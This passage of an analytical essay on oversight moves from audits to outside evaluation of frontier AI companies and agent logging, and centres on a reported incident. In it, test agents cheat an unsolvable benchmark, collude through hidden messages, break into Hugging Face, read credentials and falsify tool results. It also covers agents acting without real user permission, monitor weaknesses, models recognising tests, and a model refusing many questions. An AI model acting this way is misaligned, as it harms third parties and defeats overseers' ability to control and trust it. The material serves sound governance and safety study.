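The overseer could make gaming harder by keeping its criteria secret, but an organisation cannot deliberately meet a standard it does not know. A small factory may spend its safety budget on machine guards when the inspector is most worried about ventilation, while a large competitor can hire a former inspector to learn the criteria. Secret criteria therefore favour organisations with connections. They also make it difficult to appeal against a bad decision or to notice that an inspector has applied the rules unevenly.

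The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and the results affect how much capital they must hold. It long withheld details of its models, partly to stop banks from arranging their balance sheets to suit the models. Banks complained that they could not plan because the requirements were unpredictable, and banking groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models, but banks that can see which risks a model underestimates have a reason to take more of those risks.

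Overseers can often avoid this choice by publishing the standard and hiding only the sample. Learner drivers, for example, know every manoeuvre an examiner may ask for, but not which ones they will get or on which street. If the list covers everything that matters, preparing for the test is the same as learning to drive. This works less well when the overseer can check only a few easily measured things, because anyone who reads the list can also see what it leaves out.

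### Whether audits produce more than comfort

Power's critique describes the old audit system in Gujarat well. But after that system was reformed, the dirtiest plants polluted less, which is the best evidence against the general claim that auditing mainly produces comfort. The Indonesian road audits and California's random safety inspections also changed conduct.

In Gujarat's reformed audits, someone independent of the plant measured its pollution, and a bad result could cost the plant money. The state's extra inspections had little effect on plants that had no serious penalty to fear, so measurement alone was not enough. In Indonesia the evidence was mostly procedural, but officials feared embarrassment in front of their village. Audits of documents can therefore change conduct if people fear what the auditor may find and who will hear about it. They are least likely to do so when the audited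 party writes the documents, chooses the auditor and suffers nothing from a bad report.

This comparison is biased because researchers can run such an experiment only where they can measure the outcome, such as the amount of gravel in a road. Power was also writing about universities and hospitals, where the quality of the work is much harder to measure, so success with roads and factories does not refute him there. A university could test whether its teaching audits achieve anything by auditing half of its departments, chosen by lottery, and having outside examiners mark a sample of students' essays from every department without knowing which had been audited.

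## Outside checks on companies that build AI

An AI company's safety work is at least as hard to judge from outside as a university's teaching. Anyone can question a finished model, but the company decides how to train it, what its staff may use it for before release and whether a bad test result delays the launch. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, and keep most of these decisions secret. As with the auditors in Gujarat, the value of an outside check depends on who appoints and pays the checker, what the checker may see and publish, and what happens after a bad result.

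### Tests of finished models

Most outside testing has been done on finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three forms: independent tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack; reviews of the company's own testing methods; and trials in which specialists use the model on tasks from their own field. A biologist may notice a dangerous answer that a programmer would miss, but is still testing only one model at one point in time.

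In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in September 2026 that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem had arisen much earlier in development.

Even a good test may reveal little about ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to learn much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test several agents working together rather than a single model.

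Two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also run their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August 2025. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall.

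Each company published some results that favoured its rival, which makes the exercise more credible. But neither learned how the other trained its models or decided to release them, and either could decline to repeat the tests.

The companies' own reports fill little of the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed the criteria, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean companies disclosed less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

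According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored zero for explaining how it acquired its training data. It had mentioned public information and material from partners, users and human trainers, a description that would fit many large models. The index behind this score measures only disclosure, so a company could earn full marks by openly describing poor safety work.

### A design for auditing whole companies

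Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside auditors examine the whole company, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts are necessary. If a company says it monitors the agents its staff use, an auditor who only verified the claim could confirm that a monitor was running, even if it covered a tenth of what the agents did. The auditor needs a standard to judge whether that coverage is enough.

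The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI; theft of models or data; and social harms, such as addiction to a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and management decisions as well as software. A model that passes every test can still do harm if managers ignore a warning or a thief copies it. Auditors would therefore need to see governance records and information about how the company uses its computing power, and to interview staff.

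The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility and recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company says | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
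| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | As little as possible | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-2 audit could still find serious failings. The top level is meant to provide more certainty than the reasonable assurance of a financial audit.

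Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Companies in other industries already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. This is good evidence that outsiders can handle confidential material, but weaker evidence that they would know what to conclude from it. AI evaluators, like the first auditors under Europe's Digital Services Act, lack the settled standards that accountants have, and they still disagree about what many of their tests measure.

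AI systems also change faster than most things auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as lapsed when those conditions change. They would review slow-moving matters, such as management, periodically, add reviews after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

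To keep auditors independent, the paper suggests standard contract terms, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. Several authors work for organisations that would do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what companies have refused to show them.

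### Four companies let METR look inside

In early 2026, METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tried something closer to an audit of whole companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

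METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some reports for approval.

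METR acknowledges the weaknesses of this arrangement. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and its participation would stay private. Readers of METR's report therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left, whereas diners can see when a restaurant window has no grade. METR could solve this next time by naming the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

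Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. An auditor that upsets a client risks losing future profit, while METR risks losing future access, which a company can withdraw even if it has never paid a fee.

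The report appeared in May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A yearly audit, which suits a company's accounts, would be too slow for this risk.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out five conditions.

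The first condition is that no AI company may own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The second is that companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The third is openness about methods, access and contract terms, and direct contact with the company's board. Companies could remove material from a public report only for a limited time, and only to protect a few interests such as security and personal privacy.

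The fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The last would give them the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff but excluding sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and speak with staff.

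But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. This conflicts with the letter's first condition. Accenture may still do honest work, since research on consulting fees did not show that they corrupt financial audits. Yet it could lose more than one contract if it upsets Anthropic, and readers of a favourable report will have to bear that in mind. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. It is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

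### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and an article in the magazine Mother Jones. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
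|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; in a second project, how well OpenAI's monitors detect it | For the first project, saved versions of the model and records of training, tests and monitoring from that run |
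| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate; in 2027, how it uses them in release decisions | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to models and systems |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that the model's developers did not intend. METR is allowed to set its own priorities within the chosen run. In October it had asked for a broader scope, including access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than that request.

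Transluce's plan for 2027 covers who reads the results of model tests and what they decide, which the tests themselves don't show. Outsiders need to see this because a company can run excellent tests and still release a model that failed them.

Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

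#### What Apollo may see and say

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on testing, internal use and detection.

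OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance which claims, models and periods the assessment covers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes the finding. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

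OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there is a process for requesting interviews with others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

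An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of interviewees matters. Suppose 50 employees work on a training run and five of them know of a serious problem. If Apollo interviewed ten people chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the five would be

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) = 0.69

If OpenAI chose the ten interviewees, the chance that they included someone who had noticed the problem could be zero, even if OpenAI had no wish to conceal it. A manager who picks the most senior or articulate people may leave out the junior engineer who noticed it. Apollo could reduce the risk by asking for a few interviewees to be chosen at random and reporting any refusal.

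Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. If it found no record of the gap and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. This rule stops a mistaken rumour from being published as fact, but readers might never learn that the monitor was switched off.

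These terms fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages may show that employees doubted a test result before anyone wrote the official account. They also contain private remarks and matters unrelated to safety, so the company has a reason to limit access, but it could let evaluators search only the channels of the teams they are assessing.

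Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right. Four months on site is much longer than the six days OpenAI gave the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

### Secrets and control

AI companies have sound reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. A method that makes training cheaper can be worth a lot of money, and an evaluator may work for several rivals in the same year. Reuters has reported that companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors. Someone with wide access could also expose customers' data or unintentionally help a thief get in. Working with evaluators takes up the time of staff who run the company's own safety tests.

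A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 shows how a company can allow deep access and still control these risks. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents. The company said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

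METR and Redwood were under stricter publication controls than Apollo was in its later agreement. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so, whereas Apollo can tell readers when a redaction weakens its case.

Apollo Research argues that an independent outsider can review a company's secrets and publish only the conclusion, as financial auditors do when they sign an opinion without publishing the client's ledgers. This argument justifies keeping evidence from the public after the evaluator has seen it. The security and intellectual property exceptions in OpenAI's agreement would also let OpenAI keep evidence from the evaluator, which the argument does not justify. If OpenAI used those exceptions often, Apollo would have to base its conclusions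 on the remaining evidence.

The companies would rather keep outside assessment flexible. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that assessments can build confidence and add expertise "where appropriate", as a supplement to internal teams. Flexibility makes sense while the methods are immature, since a fixed test may soon be useless. But if each company decides what is appropriate, it can leave out the area where it expects to do worst.

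#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was backing away from its promise to embed evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. After the November announcement he described Altman's phrase about employee-like access as "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

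The sequence of events does not show why OpenAI dismissed them, and Korbak may hold a grievance against his former employer. But anyone can check his criticism of the agreements by comparing Apollo's published terms with what Altman promised.

The dismissals could still affect the evaluators' work. Apollo depends on OpenAI's employees to explain records and point out what the records omit. Employees who suspect that colleagues lost their jobs for being frank with outsiders will say less, even if the suspicion is wrong. OpenAI could reassure them by promising in writing not to punish anyone for what they tell an evaluator.

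### Paying the evaluators

Evaluators have had little secure income of their own. In December 2024 Apollo Research (2024) was seeking long-term commitments of at least $1 million a year from philanthropists, and reported that its leaders spent a lot of time raising money. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

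An evaluator that accepts no money from AI companies has less to lose by criticising them, but it may struggle to pay specialists whom those companies also want to hire. Apollo points out that outside organisations can spread the cost of expertise in detecting deception across several developers. This works only if outside assessment becomes normal practice, because a single cooperative client cannot support a whole field.

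According to Mowshowitz, *The Information* reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. But if an evaluator might one day sell itself to the company it examines, its investors have a reason to avoid conflict with that company.

Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to companies paying their own evaluators explored urgently, and the open letter asks for funding that continues after unflattering findings. The Gujarat experiment suggests how this could work. Each AI company would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use the money to assign evaluators and repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations have the necessary skills, but the body could still choose among those that do. A non-profit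 that brings its own money is still not fully independent if the company can refuse to readmit it.

### What the law requires

In late September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting this commitment. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty.

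California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must report on its risks and say how far outside evaluators helped assess them. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, and may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The law does not require an audit, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy the rule on evaluators by saying so.

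SB 53's highest penalty is $1 million per violation. If the state had a 20% chance of catching a violation, the expected fine would be at most $200,000, and by the deterrence formula the fine alone would deter only violations worth less than that to the company. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so skipping even a small part of that work could save far more than the fine. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

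Illinois goes further and will require yearly audits from 2028. Audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, but they were discredited. As in other industries, the value of the Illinois audits will depend mainly on whether developers may choose their auditors and whether anyone repeats some of the auditors' work.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 dealt with those who audit AI or certify its developers. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would also have collected reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813 proposed that private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, certify developers. The original version of SB 813 would have let certified developers use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm done by their AI. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Neither bill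 had become law by the end of 2025.

In the European Union, the AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it means the shortage weakens the rule. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

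The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only where regulations require action on a bad result, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. The extra inspections in Gujarat and the unresolved findings at Silicon Valley Bank lend some support to the first claim. The second is harder to accept as a general rule, because METR's report gave legislators evidence about risks inside four companies that no law had required those companies to disclose.

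Regulators can also act on incidents without waiting for an audit law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest those claims. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its employees testify, which none of the evaluators can do.

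## Checking the conduct of automated agents

Automated agents now do a growing share of work without anyone watching. They write software, move files and use other companies' services, sometimes for days, so there may be no employee who can testify about what an agent did. Because agents work through computers, an overseer can record their work far more fully than a factory crew's, and can test the same agent in the same situation thousands of times. But an agent cannot pay a fine, and it may do serious harm before anyone reads the record.

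| Tool | What carries over | What improves | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Fixed criteria, random samples and evidence from outside the overseen party | The auditor can read every recorded action and repeat the situation | There may be too much to read, and agents may have altered the record |
| Peer review | A reviewer who knows the work judges it | An AI reviewer can read everything within hours | A reviewer built on the same model may share its errors or excuse its conduct |
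| Transparency report | The developer publishes its own results, often in a "system card" for each model | The figures can come from thousands of repeated tests | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Compliance monitoring | Software compares conduct with a rule | Coverage can reach 100%, and software can block an action in advance | An alert may come too late, and no fine deters the next violation |

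### How the Hugging Face attack went unnoticed

OpenAI calls the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face the first known unauthorised attack by a group of agents. It began with a routine test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass.

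OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

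Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a similar message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

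The sensors and alerts had therefore worked at least twice, and the weakest part of the process was the human decision. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

### Auditing the attack afterwards

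Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, such as which models took part, what instructions the models had and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would help, so the public explanation of the causes comes mainly from OpenAI. METR had argued in July that investigators should also trace such behaviour to its origins in training. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

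The evidence changed a great deal during those six days. METR first planned a two-day visit and received about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would make almost any group of agents look guilty. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for contact with the message board, including some that METR already had. METR significantly revised its report after each return visit.

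METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. A financial auditor checks a stock list for completeness in the same way. METR concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

### What a usable log holds

A log lets an overseer establish who did what, and with whose permission, without asking the agent. The attack shows what happens when part of the log is missing.

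| Entry | What it should show | What went wrong in July |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent acted, on which model, and who started it | Until early July many agents used the same login, which cannot tell them apart |
| Authority | Who permitted the action, and within what limits | Agents took assignments from other agents that had no right to give them |
| Action | The exact command | Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
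| Tool result | What the tool actually returned | About 7% of the transcripts contained false results in places |
| Time | When it happened, by a clock the agent cannot change | Single actions had no times, so METR had to estimate them |

Authorisation is the easiest entry to overlook in an agent's log. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model often asked the user for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If a log recorded only "permission requested" and then the action, the user would appear to have approved it. The log needs a separate entry for the answer and the person who gave it.

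The agent must not be able to change the log. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An overseer should therefore have the network or the tool the agent is using write each entry and send it at once to storage that the agent's account cannot reach. Each entry can also carry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that later changes or deletions can be detected, provided that the overseer keeps the latest code somewhere else. These measures protect an entry once it is recorded, but they don't help if the tool result was already false.

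OpenAI and METR disagree about whether the agents managed to falsify the record. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR found false tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. All were obvious small tests, and METR saw no sign that agents had used them to hide anything larger, though it could not rule this out. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received. OpenAI could settle this by comparing those 96 transcripts with the logs its graders and monitors read for the same agents.

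### Replaying a situation

Overseers can come close to repeating past work with a different agent, which is impossible with human staff. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, generate a new last step. An AI monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials.

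The comparison depends on how closely the replays, in which another AI model supplied the tool results, resemble real work. A judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the replayed one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. But Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so what the models wrote about testing does not explain the improvement.

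Repetition also reveals rare faults. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. With only 100 runs, the chance of seeing it happen at all would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^100 = 0.16

Sol did the same in 36 of 100 runs, which a much smaller test would have revealed.

Copies of a model are identical, so an overseer who tests one learns about the rest, whereas testing one lorry driver reveals little about the next. But the result applies to the model together with the instructions and safeguards used in the test. In AISI's simulated cyber tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model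 ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Overseers should ask which set-up produced a result, and whether the company's own staff use the same one.

### When a sample comes too late

Suppose an overseer checks 1% of an agent's actions, chosen at random, and recognises every harmful action among them. A single harmful action then has a 1% chance of being among those checked. If the agent takes 100 such actions, the chance of catching at least one is

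1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

Random checks can therefore expose a habit, though on average the agent will have repeated it 100 times before it is first caught. They are nearly useless against a single disastrous act, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records.

Checking everything solves this only if the checks happen in time. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 29 minutes after uploading the file that opened the breach. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff receive an urgent alert and cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A pause an hour after the upload would have been too late to stop the agents from sharing the credentials.

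But the agents had broken other rules first. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company tested the system on an incident it had already studied in detail. A fast alert would also have achieved little if the person on call had again decided to let the run continue.

Irreversible actions need a check beforehand. OpenAI's coding tool has a mode in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. Checking every action this way would slow agents down, and even a low rate of false alarms would overwhelm the people who have to approve the flagged actions. An overseer could require advance approval for payments, deletions, new credentials and messages to outsiders, and review the rest afterwards.

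### Agents have nothing to pay a fine with

Deterrence works on a factory because the factory has something to lose. An agent has no money, career or liberty, and although a developer can stop it or mark its task as failed, the attack on Hugging Face shows how weak that threat can be.

The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any weakness except the specified one. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would disqualify them for it, though OpenAI had not set up that check. They kept cheating and looked for ways to make it seem legitimate. On an impossible task, an agent fails whether it complies or is caught cheating, so the penalty *F* in the deterrence condition was zero. Agents that had already seen a forbidden answer had even less to lose, and others recruited them for experiments likely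 to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

Test designers can correct part of this by giving credit to an agent that reports a task as impossible. They can also rely less on deterrence. An agent with no route to the internet doesn't have to be deterred from using it, although the agents in July found a route that OpenAI thought it had closed. OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent barriers. A government can also fine the company that runs the agent, since the company, unlike the agent, has money to lose.

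Developers mostly try to change the agent through training, which rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. Detection rates matter even more here than in an inspection, because a model that cheats successfully in training becomes more likely to cheat again, whereas a factory that escapes an inspector keeps its gain. OpenAI found that an agent it had asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original had obtained the original and copied it. The automatic grader rewarded the result. Such cheating increased over the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack.

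Training against the faults that a monitor detects can also leave the undetected ones in place. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a large test, and the monitor detects 80 of those cases. After training, five of the detected cases and 15 of the undetected ones remain. Detected misconduct has fallen by 94%, from 80 cases to five. Total misconduct has fallen by 80%, which is still a large improvement, but the monitor now misses three quarters of what is left. To notice this, the developer needs a second monitor that was not used in the training.

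### Copies fail together

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it. It is hard to imagine nine in ten employees of a large company doing the same within hours.

The average rate at which agents accept bad requests can mislead. Suppose it is 10%. Among 500 people who decide separately, about 50 would accept a given request and 450 would be left to object or report it. Among 500 copies of one model, nearly all might refuse nine kinds of request and nearly all accept the tenth. The average is the same, but hardly any copies would be left to object to the tenth request or report it. Oversight of human organisations depends heavily on people who report wrongdoing, since employees' tips expose far more fraud than external auditors do.

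Identical models were only part of the reason. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, but they also read each other's messages, and OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. They also faced similar frustrations. The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

Many clean runs in one situation therefore reveal little about how an agent behaves in a different one, just as checking many invoices from one clerk reveals little about the other clerks. The runs should cover many situations, including tasks that cannot be done and requests from other agents.

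Identical copies also make repairs easier. A company that discovers a corrupt purchasing manager still has to investigate its other purchasing managers, whereas a developer can withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once, if it knows where all the copies are. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but six days later it found another version still running.

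### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to deceive people, and their experiment showed how a model's awareness that it is being evaluated can distort a result. They measured "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. Other researchers independently built 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 situations, that were designed to differ from the training material.

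After the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). In a separate test based on ordinary conversations with users, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests used different methods, so the falls are not directly comparable.

But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning partway through and let them continue. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising a test. OpenAI compares this to a person who is punished for cheating and learns only to be more careful.

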